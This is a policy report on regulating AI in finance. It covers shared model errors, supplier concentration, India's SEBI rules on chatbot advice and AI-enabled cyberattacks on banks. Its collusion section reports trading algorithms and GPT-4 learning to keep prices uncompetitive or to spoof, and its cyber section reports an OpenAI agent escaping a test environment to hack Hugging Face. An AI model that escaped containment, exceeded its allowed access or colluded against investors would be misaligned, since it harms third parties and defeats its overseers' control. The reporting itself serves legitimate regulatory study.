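Regulators could measure shared errors by sending every bank the same 500 fraud cases. If two banks each missed 25 cases and their errors were independent, they would have only one or two missed cases in common. An overlap of 12 would mean the banks share a weakness, and the regulator could read those 12 cases to see what they had in common. The regulator would not need access to any model. Researchers are working on formal versions of this test, including an error-correlation index for credit by Sahoo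 and Sahoo that *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) cites.

### Whether shared models shut people out of credit

If every lender uses similar models, an applicant refused by one may be refused by all. Kim and colleagues tested this with job applications by simulating employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of that agreement is legitimate, because all the employers were filling the same job and some applicants were presumably unsuited to it, just as some borrowers can't repay.

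In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a shared algorithm raises the risk of shutting people out, and judge the whole problem less serious than critics suppose. Raghavan's view carries some weight because he co-wrote the 2021 paper that put the original worry into mathematical form. One argument for their view is that employers fill about the same number of jobs whichever algorithm they use, and the applicants they favour get more offers to choose from.

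That argument is weaker for loans. An employer with a vacancy goes down its list until someone accepts, but a bank has no fixed number of loans to make and can lend less. In a country where many people have no credit history, a shared model that counts a blank history against applicants could lead every bank to reject the same people. A regulator could check by asking a credit bureau how many people applied to three or more lenders in a year and got no loan, and whether that number rose as lenders adopted AI.

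### Maps, exit plans and direct oversight

The frameworks differ over who should deal with concentration:

| Framework | Who acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore: MAS guidelines | Each firm | Expects firms to manage the risks of their own third-party AI |
| India: IT outsourcing directions | Each bank | Tell banks to assess their reliance on a few suppliers |
| India: RBI committee | The state and the industry | Recommends shared computing and Indian financial models |
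| Brazil: Resolution 4,893 | Each bank, then the central bank | Requires notice of important cloud and data contracts |
| FSB: 2025 monitoring report | National authorities | Suggests indicators of dependence; voluntary |
| UK: critical third parties regime | Financial regulators | Puts duties directly on suppliers that the Treasury designates |
| EU: Digital Operational Resilience Act | European supervisors | Lets them oversee designated technology suppliers |

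A supplier map is the cheapest response, and the others depend on it. A regulator could compile it from the supplier and model version entries in banks' AI inventories. The Banco Central do Brasil already has some of this information because banks must notify it of important cloud contracts, though a notice that names the cloud company may not identify the model. The RBI showed the value of this kind of knowledge in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The RBI announced the same day that only ten Indian banks and lenders had suffered disruptions, all of them minor.

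A map of dependence on model providers shows an attacker which supplier to target, so the regulator should publish the index but keep the suppliers' names confidential.

Exit plans that work well for one bank work badly when many banks use them at once. Suppose eight of the ten banks use model A and name model B as their fallback, while the other two already use B. If A's developer stops serving the country, demand for B will suddenly be five times as large. B's supplier may ration its service or put larger customers ahead of the imaginary mid-sized bank. A supervisor would approve all eight plans if it read them separately. If it compared them, it would quickly notice the shared fallback and could ask some banks to choose another or to plan for a week without AI.

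Using several suppliers also has drawbacks. The Financial Stability Board warns that too many can make a firm's systems complex and hard to manage, and a small bank may struggle to test even one model properly. A second model is also an imperfect check on the first. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites research on medical question answering in which agreement among models was a weak sign that an answer was right.

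Britain and the European Union go further by letting financial authorities supervise important suppliers directly. Under British rules in force since January 2025, a supplier that the Treasury designates as critical must test how it would cope with severe disruption and must report serious incidents to the regulators. The EU's supervisors can demand information from designated suppliers, inspect them and make recommendations. The first EU list of designated suppliers, in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as India's Tata Consultancy Services, but no specialist model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

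Direct oversight helps most with outages. An inspector can check whether a cloud company has a working backup site, but not whether its customers' models all misjudge restaurants. Direct oversight also works only if the supplier wants to stay in the market. India is big enough to insist on inspections, but a developer might leave Kenya rather than accept them. Smaller countries would probably do better to act as a group or ask British and European supervisors what they learn about shared suppliers, and to use their own staff to map which local banks a supplier's problems would affect. India's outsourcing rules offer another way to oversee suppliers, since they already require contracts that let the RBI inspect a bank's IT suppliers.

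### Losing access to a foreign model

A bank can lose access to a model because of a decision by the developer, the developer's government or the bank's own government. British banks that rent American models face this risk too, but it is greater for banks in India, Brazil or Kenya, because their governments have less influence in Washington and Beijing.

Developers choose where and to whom they sell their models. OpenAI cut off access to its models from China in July 2024, and developers restrict some models with strong hacking abilities to selected customers. A bank in a small market has no say in such decisions and may get little warning.

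Foreign governments can restrict exports of the technology or sanction the customer. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India, Brazil, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and controlled exports of the most powerful closed models. A new administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. Sanctions can take effect more suddenly. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Nayara had broken no Indian law, and a bank could lose services in the same way because of who owns its shares.

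A bank's own government may also object to a foreign supplier. India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in June 2020 after a border clash, so an Indian bank that rents a Chinese model has to consider how both the Indian and Chinese governments might act.

American and Chinese models carry somewhat different risks because of how developers offer them. The leading American models are mostly offered as a paid service, so the developer can end access quickly. Many Chinese models have open weights, so a bank can download a copy that nobody can take back. According to the Financial Stability Board, six of the 25 top language models on a popular leaderboard had open licences in July 2025, and three of the four developers behind those six were Chinese. If the developer of a downloaded model stopped publishing new versions, however, the bank's copy would still work but would fall further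 behind newer models each year.

A bank could rent an American model for daily use and keep a downloaded Chinese one as a fallback, so that no single foreign government could take away both. The two might also make somewhat different mistakes. In experiments by Begin and colleagues, ten forecasters using a mix of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen were worth about 2.3 independent ones, compared with 1.4 when all ten used a single model. But running a fallback requires machines that most small banks don't have.

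### India's case for shared computing and home-grown models

The RBI committee argued that relying on foreign providers for core financial models could make the system vulnerable, and that models trained mainly on English and Western text might perform poorly in India's languages.

It suggested building small language models for narrow tasks or adapting existing open-weight models, and did not assume that India needs a giant model of its own. It also described "Trinity" models, each built for one combination of language, task and field, such as answering questions in Marathi about credit risk for small businesses. These are cheaper to build than a giant model, but covering India's 22 officially recognised languages across, for example, ten tasks and five fields would take 1,100 of them, and someone would have to test and update each one.

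A shared computing centre, owned publicly or by the industry, could keep an open-weight model ready as a fallback for banks that lose their usual supplier. Pooling saves money when members need help at different times, but after a foreign provider withdrew, they would all need it in the same week, so the centre would have to be large. It could cut costs by supporting only essential uses, such as fraud checks, and leaving chatbots until later.

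Every bank would also come to depend on the centre. India has seen this with UPI, its shared payment system, which gave small banks the same payment service as large ones but had several nationwide outages in March and April 2025. The centre's chips would still come from abroad, so an export ban would stop it from growing. The chips it had already bought would keep working, which would give the banks time to adjust.

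Whether a domestic model reduces the risk of shared errors depends on how many banks use it and how it was built. In the earlier example of five banks, each bank's foreign model misses 5% of fraud patterns, including 2% that all the models miss. An Indian model might miss 8% overall because its developer had less money, but catch half of that shared 2% because it was trained on Indian fraud cases.

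| Arrangement | Average share of patterns missed | Share missed by all five banks |
|---|---|---|
| Five different foreign models | 5% | 2% |
| The Indian model at all five banks | 8% | 8% |
| The Indian model at two banks, foreign models at three | 6.2% | About 1% |

If all five banks switch, the country will depend on one weaker model instead of on foreign providers, and four times as many frauds will get past all five. If only two switch, each of them will miss more fraud than before, but half as many fraud patterns will get past all five banks. Those two would bear the extra fraud losses while others got most of the benefit, so they might reasonably expect a subsidy, or at least quick warnings from the other three.

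The weaker model may not be weaker at every task. Many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, according to research cited in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). An Indian model might well match a foreign one at reading Marathi loan files even if it is far behind at mathematics.

The example assumes that the Indian model has learned something different. If its developer starts from a foreign open-weight model, as the committee suggests some could, the new model may repeat the old one's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they shared a base architecture, and two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A model adapted in this way would protect Indian banks if a foreign provider withdrew, but would protect them much less from shared mistakes. If the government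 also wants a model that makes different mistakes, it should fund new data, such as loan files in languages that foreign developers neglect and fraud cases that banks have pooled with customers' names removed.

For these reasons India would probably gain from having a domestic model but lose from making it compulsory. Even without a rule, lenders could face strong pressure to adopt it, because state-owned banks tend to follow the government's lead and small lenders would find a free public model hard to refuse. If more than a set share of banking assets, such as 40%, relied on one model for important decisions, the RBI could require banks to show how they would manage without it. The threshold should be the same for an Indian model as for an American or Chinese one.

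## Supervising AI in investment advice and trading

A central bank mainly tries to keep banks solvent and payments working. A securities regulator protects investors and keeps markets fair, and a broker can stay solvent while its clients lose their savings in unsuitable funds. The securities regulator therefore looks at what firms tell clients, whether anyone is manipulating prices, and whether too many people are trading in the same direction for the market to absorb.

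Errors in investment advice are also harder to correct than errors in banking. A bank whose chatbot gives a customer a made-up fee can check the fee schedule and refund the difference. But if a broker's chatbot gives a client a made-up past return for a fund, she may not find out for years, and nobody can be sure what she would have bought instead.

### India's rule on who is responsible

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) began collecting information on AI in 2019, six years before the RBI's surveys. Malik (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Governance* that brokers, exchanges and mutual funds must report every quarter on their AI systems, even if they have none. According to a SEBI memo to its board, *Assigning responsibility for the use of artificial intelligence tools*, the reports showed that brokers used AI for surveillance, identity checks and executing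 orders, while mutual funds used it for customer service and for sorting customers into groups.

The memo proposed making firms responsible for these tools. The resulting rule, regulation 16C, came into force on 10 February 2025 (SCC Online, 2025). SEBI's *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Intermediaries) (Amendment) Regulations, 2025* (2025) makes any SEBI-regulated person who uses AI "solely responsible" for the security of investors' data, for the output they rely on, and for obeying the law. This applies whether the firm built or bought the tool, and however little the firm uses it. SEBI can take any action it sees fit over a breach, including suspending or cancelling the firm's registration.

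The word "solely" means that a broker cannot blame its software vendor when answering to SEBI. The broker can probably still claim its losses back from the vendor under their contract. Regulation 16C does not give clients a new right to compensation, so they still have to use the existing complaint and dispute procedures.

Unlike Singapore's guidelines, the regulation is binding, and it is general enough to still apply as technology changes. But it gives brokers no guidance on keeping chatbots from misleading people.

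### What SEBI proposed in 2025, and what is still missing

SEBI tried to fill that gap on 20 June 2025 with a consultation paper, *Guidelines for Responsible Usage of AI/ML in Indian Securities Markets*.

| Area | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Governance | A senior manager with technical knowledge in charge; a skilled internal team; a fallback if the system fails; audits by people who didn't build it |
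| Disclosure | Clear information for clients on the system's purpose, risks, limits, accuracy and fees, and on the quality of its data |
| Testing | Tests away from the live market, under normal and stressed conditions, then continuous monitoring |
| Fairness | No favouring of one group of clients; checks for bias in the data |
| Security | Policies on privacy and cybersecurity; reports of data breaches and technical glitches |

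The testing proposals include shadow testing, in which a new system processes live traffic before the firm puts it into service. A broker could run a new chatbot on real questions for a month, show its answers only to staff and count the mistakes.

Firms would also send SEBI their audit findings and regular accuracy results. Accuracy is much harder to define for a recommendation than for a fund's past return, which has a correct figure. For example, a chatbot that always recommended shares would look accurate for as long as the market rose.

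SEBI also wanted firms to document their models so that outcomes are "explainable, traceable and repeatable". A rented language model can't reliably produce repeatable outcomes, because its answers vary between runs. The proposed records are more useful. Firms would keep detailed logs and store inputs and outputs for at least five years, so an examiner could read what the chatbot told a client long after the developer had retired the model. Storage would cost little, since 10,000 chats a day at 5 kilobytes each would take up about 91 gigabytes over five years, which fits on a memory card.

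SEBI proposed lighter rules for AI that doesn't directly affect clients, such as tools for internal compliance, surveillance and cybersecurity. Firms would still have to test and review these tools and protect their data, but they would be exempt from the requirements for a senior manager, an independent audit, detailed logs and fairness checks. The list of remaining duties needs revision because it includes sensitivity to users' cultural backgrounds, which has little relevance to a malware scanner, and cites a paragraph 5.1(n) that the paper doesn't contain.

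Internal tools can do a lot of harm to investors. Suppose a broker's surveillance system catches 90% of suspicious trades in large companies but only 40% in small ones, whose prices are easier to manipulate. Everyone who buys the small companies' shares is worse off, and the broker may never notice without an independent audit. If systems were rated by the harm they could do, this one would be high-risk even though no client ever sees it.

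SEBI had still not issued final guidelines in the second half of November 2026, 17 months after the draft. Business Standard's *Sebi plans AI guardrails for capital markets, focus on investor protection* (2026) quoted its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, as saying they would come "soon". Six days later, Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) described them as still in preparation. Brokers are therefore subject to the binding regulation 16C and quarterly reporting, but the detailed proposals on testing and records remain a draft.

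Pandey's speeches suggest what might change. In October he described a tiered framework with accountability standards, data controls, kill switches and human oversight, according to IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026). The 2025 draft mentioned kill switches only in an annex of possible measures, so SEBI may have decided to make them a main requirement. It is also exploring a sandbox where firms could test AI tools under supervision.

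### A chatbot suggests a fund

Suppose a client of an Indian broker tells its chatbot that she has ₹100,000 to invest for five years and asks where to put it. India's 2013 regulations on investment advisers define advice broadly. It covers advice on buying, selling or otherwise dealing in securities, given for the client's benefit by any means of communication. They exclude advice that is widely available to the public, such as a newspaper column. The definition is older than today's chatbots, so how it applies to them is partly a matter of interpretation:

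| What the chatbot does | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Explains what an index fund is | Education |
| Lists the ten cheapest index funds, the same for everyone | Information |
| Names one fund because she has ₹100,000 and five years | Investment advice |
| Names the fund and buys it for her | Advice and execution, by an AI agent |

A chatbot gives investment advice when it tailors a suggestion to a customer's circumstances. A disclaimer that "this is not investment advice" is unlikely to help much if the chatbot then tells the customer which fund to buy.

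A broker that gives advice only as a side activity doesn't have to register separately as an adviser, but when it advises, it must still meet conduct duties such as finding out how much risk the client can take and checking that the product suits her. A chatbot that gives this advice therefore needs to ask about the client's income, debts and savings before it recommends a product. A share fund, for example, is a bad choice for someone who will need the money for a hospital bill next spring, however good the fund's record.

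Since January 2025, SEBI has required registered advisers to tell clients how far they use AI. The draft guidelines would also require disclosure of the system's limits and accuracy. Their list of disclosures, which SEBI calls non-exhaustive, doesn't include whether the broker earns more from the fund it suggests, which may matter most to the client. If one fund pays the broker 1% a year and a similar one pays 0.1%, a client's ₹100,000 investment earns the broker ₹1,000 a year in the first fund and ₹100 in the second. A vendor that tuned the broker's chatbot to increase revenue could make it favour the first fund without anybody intending to mislead the client.

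General rules on conflicts of interest can still apply to advice like this. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed going further by requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate such conflicts instead of disclosing them. Firms objected that the proposal was so broad it would cover ordinary portfolio software, and the commission withdrew it in June 2025. Malik concludes that American oversight of AI in securities markets now relies almost entirely on laws that don't mention the technology.

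To protect both itself and SEBI, the broker should keep a record of the client's answers about her finances, the full conversation, the fund data the software retrieved, the model version, the disclosures she saw and any order that followed. The final suggestion alone wouldn't show whether the chatbot had ignored something she said.

Suppose a broker's chatbot tells an investor that a fund returned 18% a year over the past five years, when the true figure is 11%. At 18%, ₹100,000 would have grown to about ₹229,000, and at 11% to about ₹169,000. Under regulation 16C, the broker is responsible to SEBI for the false figure, even if a foreign developer's model produced it and a vendor's filter missed it. SEBI can also impose civil penalties without proving intent, as India's Supreme Court held in 2006.

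Her own loss is harder to establish, because past returns don't guarantee future ones. If the fund then earns 8% a year, and she can show that she would otherwise have bought one that earned 10%, she is about ₹14,000 worse off after five years. That is much less than the ₹60,000 gap between the true and invented histories. If the fund does well, she may have lost nothing, though the broker still misled her.

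The broker can prevent most such errors by using ordinary software to insert the return from a fund database, as a bank can do with its fees. The model would still have to explain the figure, and may explain it badly.

Regulation 16C doesn't protect an investor who asks a general-purpose chatbot for advice, because no broker is responsible for the answer. Many Indians already take advice from outside the regulated industry. Pandey said that about six in ten investors rely on social media influencers for at least some decisions, IANS reported. If SEBI's rules made brokers' chatbots refuse every useful question, some clients would ask a chatbot that nobody supervises. This is a decent reason to let brokers' chatbots give simple advice, provided that the firm keeps records and pays for its mistakes.

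### Brazil, Malaysia and the international toolkit

Brazil's securities commission, the Comissão de Valores Mobiliários, regulated automated advice before chatbots became common. Under its Resolution 19, from 2021, using automated systems or algorithms doesn't reduce an adviser's responsibilities. The adviser must also keep the source code available to inspectors.

The resolution's inspection rule suits a robo-adviser, a program that applies fixed rules to a client's answers to choose a portfolio. An inspector could read the source code and find the rule that sends cautious clients to bond funds. A chatbot's source code would reveal much less, because most of its behaviour comes from the model's parameters. Although the resolution doesn't name generative AI, its rule on responsibility works well for a chatbot, but its inspection rule needs something like SEBI's proposed logs.

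Malaysia's Securities Commission has licensed automated portfolio managers under a dedicated framework since 2017. Its guidelines on technology risk, in force since August 2024, include principles for firms that adopt AI and machine learning.

| Country | Main text | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | Regulation 16C, binding | AI-specific; the firm is solely responsible |
| India | 2025 consultation paper | AI-specific, but still a draft |
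| Brazil | Resolution 19, binding | Covers automated advice; doesn't name generative AI |
| Malaysia | Technology risk guidelines | Include principles on AI |
| United States | Existing duties of brokers and advisers | No AI-specific rule after the 2025 withdrawal |

Much of SEBI's draft comes from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), through which these regulators work together. In 2021 IOSCO suggested six measures, including a responsible senior manager, continuous testing, clear contracts with suppliers and disclosure to clients. SEBI summarises all six, repeats some of their wording and adds some firmer duties, such as the five-year records and the accuracy results.

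IOSCO returned to the subject in March 2025 with a consultation report, *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets*. According to Malik, the report drew on surveys of 30 regulators and self-regulatory bodies, plus 184 responses gathered through IOSCO's affiliate members. The most common uses of AI were communicating with clients, algorithmic trading and automated advice. Most firms still used generative AI only for internal jobs such as drafting and coding. The report made no policy recommendations.

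IOSCO published a toolkit for supervisors on 25 May 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026), it is non-binding and covers generative AI and AI agents throughout a system's life. It offers approaches to governance, disclosure and record keeping, as well as metrics for tracking how widely firms use AI, according to Investment Executive's *IOSCO takes on growing AI risk*. SEBI is already putting the toolkit into practice, VCCircle's *SEBI weighs domestic AI model for securities trading, says Chairman Tuhin Pandey* (2026) reported. The toolkit could help regulators without AI rules even more, because their examiners could use it to check whether firms are meeting their existing duties.

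### Good advice that moves the market

Advice that suits each client can still cause trouble if everyone receives it at once. Suppose several brokers' chatbots run on the same model and lead 200,000 clients to invest ₹10,000 each in the same small-company fund, for a total of ₹2 billion. After a bad quarter, the chatbots start advising caution and half of these clients sell, so the fund has to raise ₹1 billion. If the shares it holds trade ₹500 million a day in total and the fund limits its sales to a fifth of that, raising the money takes ten trading days. Clients expect their money sooner, so the fund sells faster, which pushes prices down, and the clients who stayed in bear part of the cost.

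Some experimental evidence on herding is reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated a classic laboratory experiment with language models in place of people. Each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own hints and copied other traders less than human participants had. Instructions to maximise profit could still lead the models to follow others.

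This result is reassuring about copying, but chatbots can make the same choice without copying each other. Each trader in the experiment gets a different hint, whereas brokers' chatbots mostly read the same prices and news. Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models trade more alike. Regulators should probably worry less about chatbots copying each other than about several of them reaching the same conclusion independently.

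SEBI's draft suggests encouraging firms to use varied models and data, and having exchanges watch for herding. Pandey has said that SEBI is also exploring an AI model for the securities market, built and governed in India as public infrastructure. Like a shared model for banks, it could promote the similarity that SEBI wants to avoid, unless SEBI limited it to tasks such as translation and document checks rather than choosing funds.

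As with banks' fraud models, a regulator can measure this similarity with a shared test. It could write 100 imaginary client profiles, give them to every large broker's chatbot and compare the funds the chatbots name. If 40 funds suited each client and two chatbots each picked one at random, they would agree on two or three of the 100 profiles. Agreement on 50 would justify a closer look, though the reason might be innocent, such as one fund being much cheaper than the rest.

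### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Trading algorithms can also learn to keep prices unfair without any agreement between their owners. Suppose two firms' algorithms offer to buy and sell the same share, and each earns the gap between its buying and selling prices. If both keep the gap wide, each makes ₹6,000 a day. If only one narrows it, that algorithm takes all the business and makes ₹10,000, while the other makes nothing. If both narrow it, each makes ₹3,000.

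A trading algorithm that undercuts its rival by narrowing the gap between its buying and selling prices earns more on the first day. But if the rival narrows its own gap from the next day on, the algorithm will have made ₹16,000 after three days, compared with ₹18,000 if it had left its gap alone. Through trial and error, an algorithm can learn to keep its gap wide without being programmed to, and investors then pay that wider gap on every trade.

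In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which algorithms with inside knowledge of an asset's value learned how aggressively to trade on it. The algorithms learned to hold back and made more than they would have under competition, though they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

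They did this in two ways. When prices were fairly calm, they learned to punish a rival that traded too aggressively, much as in the example. When random trading made prices noisy, a few unlucky losses led them to avoid aggressive trading permanently. Because they all learned to be too cautious in the same way, they all profited.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for two competing sellers over 300 rounds. Prices settled above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on small differences in the wording of the instructions. The sellers were trading ordinary goods in an artificial market, so the result doesn't show how often this happens on a stock exchange. But it suggests that examiners should read the instructions a firm gives its model and test what happens when the wording changes.

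Algorithms may also learn other forms of abuse by accident. According to Malik, the Dutch markets regulator warned in April 2026 that a system rewarded for profitable trades could learn spoofing, or placing orders without intending to complete them in order to move the price. The regulator insists that a firm stays responsible for what a self-learning model does, and regulation 16C has the same effect in India.

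Holding firms responsible for their algorithms doesn't help much if nobody can detect collusion. SEBI's draft suggests regular audits for collusive patterns. An auditor could run two copies of a firm's algorithm in a simulated market, force one to undercut the other, and see whether the other retaliates. This test would catch algorithms that retaliate but miss those whose pricing is uncompetitive only because it is too cautious. The auditor should therefore also add a simple competitor that always quotes a narrow gap between its buying and selling prices, and measure how much cheaper trading becomes for investors.

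## Preparing banks for AI that finds and exploits software flaws

Criminals with a capable AI model can attack a bank that uses no AI. Until 2026, financial regulators mostly asked about banks' own use of AI. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company released it only to selected partners. Every bank runs on software with undiscovered flaws, so supervisors then had to consider what would happen when attackers got a similar tool.

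### What the models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced AI models with hacking exercises in which they must find a planted weakness. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that Anthropic's Mythos solved 68.6% of the expert-level exercises and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, solved 71.4%. The gap is too small to rank the two models, but the results show that Anthropic's lead lasted only weeks. Each model also took over an entire simulated company network in some attempts.

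By December the results were much stronger. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The test was easier for the models in some ways, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A real bank with an alert security team would be harder to break into. Still, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on the same network.

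Attacks are also getting cheaper. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that a full attack with Mythos would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in computing, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. The lower range covers a single attempt, and a weak model may need hundreds of attempts to succeed once. But in the December test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per attempt was $168, so $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts, compared with one or two at the earlier Mythos price. Small banks that were once not worth a skilled attacker's time could become targets.

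Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. Aldasoro and colleagues still think the costs may favour attackers, because a bank has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in.

An AI agent may carry out an attack without a criminal directing it. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Seers reported for Reuters. In October India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued an advisory on unauthorised access by agents under evaluation. The securities regulator, SEBI, lists the advisory on its *Cyber Suraksha* portal.

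### Singapore's taskforce and the FSB's letters

In early May, MAS met the chief executives of major financial institutions to discuss the threat. According to Oh (2026), in *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats*, the message was that boards should take responsibility for the risk instead of leaving it to their IT teams. On 28 July, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore announced a joint taskforce, whose members had been working together since May.

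The taskforce shares experience across the industry, tests AI tools for defence and writes guidance on new controls. Its listed members are the two founders, the country's three big banks, the stock exchange and two companies that run payment infrastructure (MAS and ABS, 2026). These are the institutions whose failure would do the most damage, and a small group can act quickly. But the list includes no insurer, foreign bank or small payment firm, so the guidance will need to work for firms that had no part in writing it.

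In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 31 August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, called cyber risk the most immediate concern from frontier models and asked governments to support the models' safe release (FSB, 2026). According to Seers, he also warned that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of such models.

Bailey also wanted financial firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", which means starting with empty machines and reinstalling everything from clean copies (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). This is demanding because many banks have practised switching to a backup site but not rebuilding the systems that both sites share. If an intruder has altered those systems, the backup site may contain the same alterations.

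Bailey wrote to the G20 again on 12 October. With the letter he sent a note on stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value) and the FSB's final practices on adopting AI, according to the FSB's *Financial Innovation* page. Those practices mainly help a bank manage its own AI, so a supervisor needs another source for guidance on how quickly a bank should repair a flaw.

### India's deadlines for fixing flaws

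India's authorities moved early and issued a lot of advice. In April, RBI officials discussed Mythos with the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England, as Manikandan and Gopakumar reported for Reuters. On 5 May, SEBI announced a taskforce and published its *Advisory on Emerging Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools for Vulnerability Detection* (2026). In the advisory, SEBI tells firms to install security fixes immediately, press their suppliers for fixes, and keep a list of the software links that connect other companies' systems to theirs.

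SEBI wants everyone its advisory addresses, from stock exchanges to investment advisers, to prepare a long-term plan for using AI in cyber defence. An exchange needs such a plan, but an adviser who works alone would gain more from automatic updates and a good login system.

CERT-In published the most specific guidance on 25 May. CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) suggests these times for repairing a flaw or otherwise removing the danger:

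| Type of flaw | Suggested time |
|---|---|
| Attackers already use it, and it affects vital systems open to the internet | 12 hours, where feasible |
| Critical, and reachable from outside | 1 day |
| Attackers already use it, and it affects internal systems | 1 day, unless other documented controls are in place |
| Critical, in a valuable internal system | 3 days |
| High severity | 5 days |

The times are not binding, but they matter because the speed of fixes affects how many flaws a bank has open at once. Aldasoro and colleagues count almost 20 newly published critical flaws a day worldwide after 1 April 2026, up from 10 a day in 2022 to 2025, though they warn that the count also reflects the growth of the software industry. Suppose 1% of these flaws affect the imaginary bank, or one every five days. If the bank installs fixes once a month, each flaw stays open for 15 days on average,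 so the bank has three open critical flaws on a typical day. If it fixes each flaw within a day, it has at most 0.2 open on average, so on most days it has none.

Installing fixes quickly is risky because a faulty one can stop a bank's systems, as the CrowdStrike update did in 2024. A bank can reduce this risk by testing the fix on a copy of the system for a few hours while it disconnects the real system from the internet. Small banks often have no such copy, and if a regulator enforced a 12-hour deadline on them, the resulting outages might outnumber the attacks prevented.

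In June the RBI's deputy governor, Swaminathan J, said the central bank was fully equipped to handle the threat and had sent advisories to the firms it regulates, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*. The lenders were less ready. On 8 and 9 October, thieves took about $2 million from two Mumbai lenders in more than 700 instant transfers, after compromising the link that carried the lenders' payment instructions to ICICI Bank. The RBI then asked banks to prove that they were following its existing rules and to explain how they were preparing for AI-related risks, as VCCircle's *RBI tightens cyber checks on lenders after spate of hacks* (2026) reports. One of its sources, a consultant to large banks, said banks were slow to implement the rules.

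It isn't clear how much AI contributed to that theft. On 9 October, CERT-In warned that such attackers might be using AI-assisted tools. By November, CERT-In and the home ministry's cybercrime centre were warning that criminals were using AI agents to break into financial firms, move money at machine speed and delete the records (Ranjan, *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*, 2026). The updated warning covered lenders, payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges (Deccan Chronicle, *Cert-In*, 2026). A bank needs much the same protection whether a person or an agent sends the 700 transfers, but it has less time to react to an agent.

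The RBI's pressure has also set off a rush to hire security chiefs, who are in short supply in India, according to Business Standard's *AI risks, Reserve Bank of India nudge spur a cybersecurity talent rush* (2026). If big banks hire most of the available specialists, the smaller lenders that thieves already consider "softer targets" may end up with fewer than before.

### The Brazilian thefts and the rules that followed

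Brazil wrote its strictest cyber rules before Mythos existed, after two large thefts through companies that connect financial institutions to the central bank's payment systems. In June 2025 thieves got in through C&M Software. They did not need an advanced AI model because, according to police, an employee had sold them a login. They took R$541 million from one client, BMP, and press estimates of the total reached R$800 million or more. In August thieves sent about R$710 million in unauthorised Pix transfers through another provider, Sinqia, according to its owner, Evertec. Authorities later froze or recovered part of the money.

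The central bank tightened its rules for these providers in September 2025. It also capped transfers at R$15,000 (about $2,800 at the time) for institutions that connected through them, until they met the stricter standards. At that limit, stealing R$541 million would take more than 36,000 transfers. A cap on each transfer would have done little for the Mumbai lenders, whose stolen transfers averaged less than $2,900. An hourly limit on the total leaving an account would have helped them more.

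Under the September rules, institutions with their own connection to the network faced looser requirements than those that used a provider. Brazil closed this gap in December 2025 with two resolutions. The National Monetary Council's CMN Resolution 5,274 amends the cloud and cybersecurity rules for banks, and the central bank's BCB Resolution 538 does the same for payment institutions and brokers. Firms had until 1 March 2026 to comply with both, five weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos.

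Banco Central do Brasil's *Voto 88/2025–CMN* (2025) contains the proposed text of the council's resolution and the reasons for it. Several of its requirements would help against an AI-assisted attack:

| Requirement | How it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the systems for Pix and for transfers between banks separate from everything else | An intruder who gets into the email system is still some way from the money | A forgotten connection can undo the separation |
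| Deny suppliers access to the bank's private keys, which sign its payments | A break-in at a supplier doesn't let thieves sign as the bank | The bank must guard the keys itself |
| Check that each transaction is intact before signing it | The bank can catch a payment that someone has altered | The check is only as reliable as the records it uses |
| Watch for unusual activity, especially at night and on days off | An attack at 3 am sets off an alarm | Someone must be awake to act on it |
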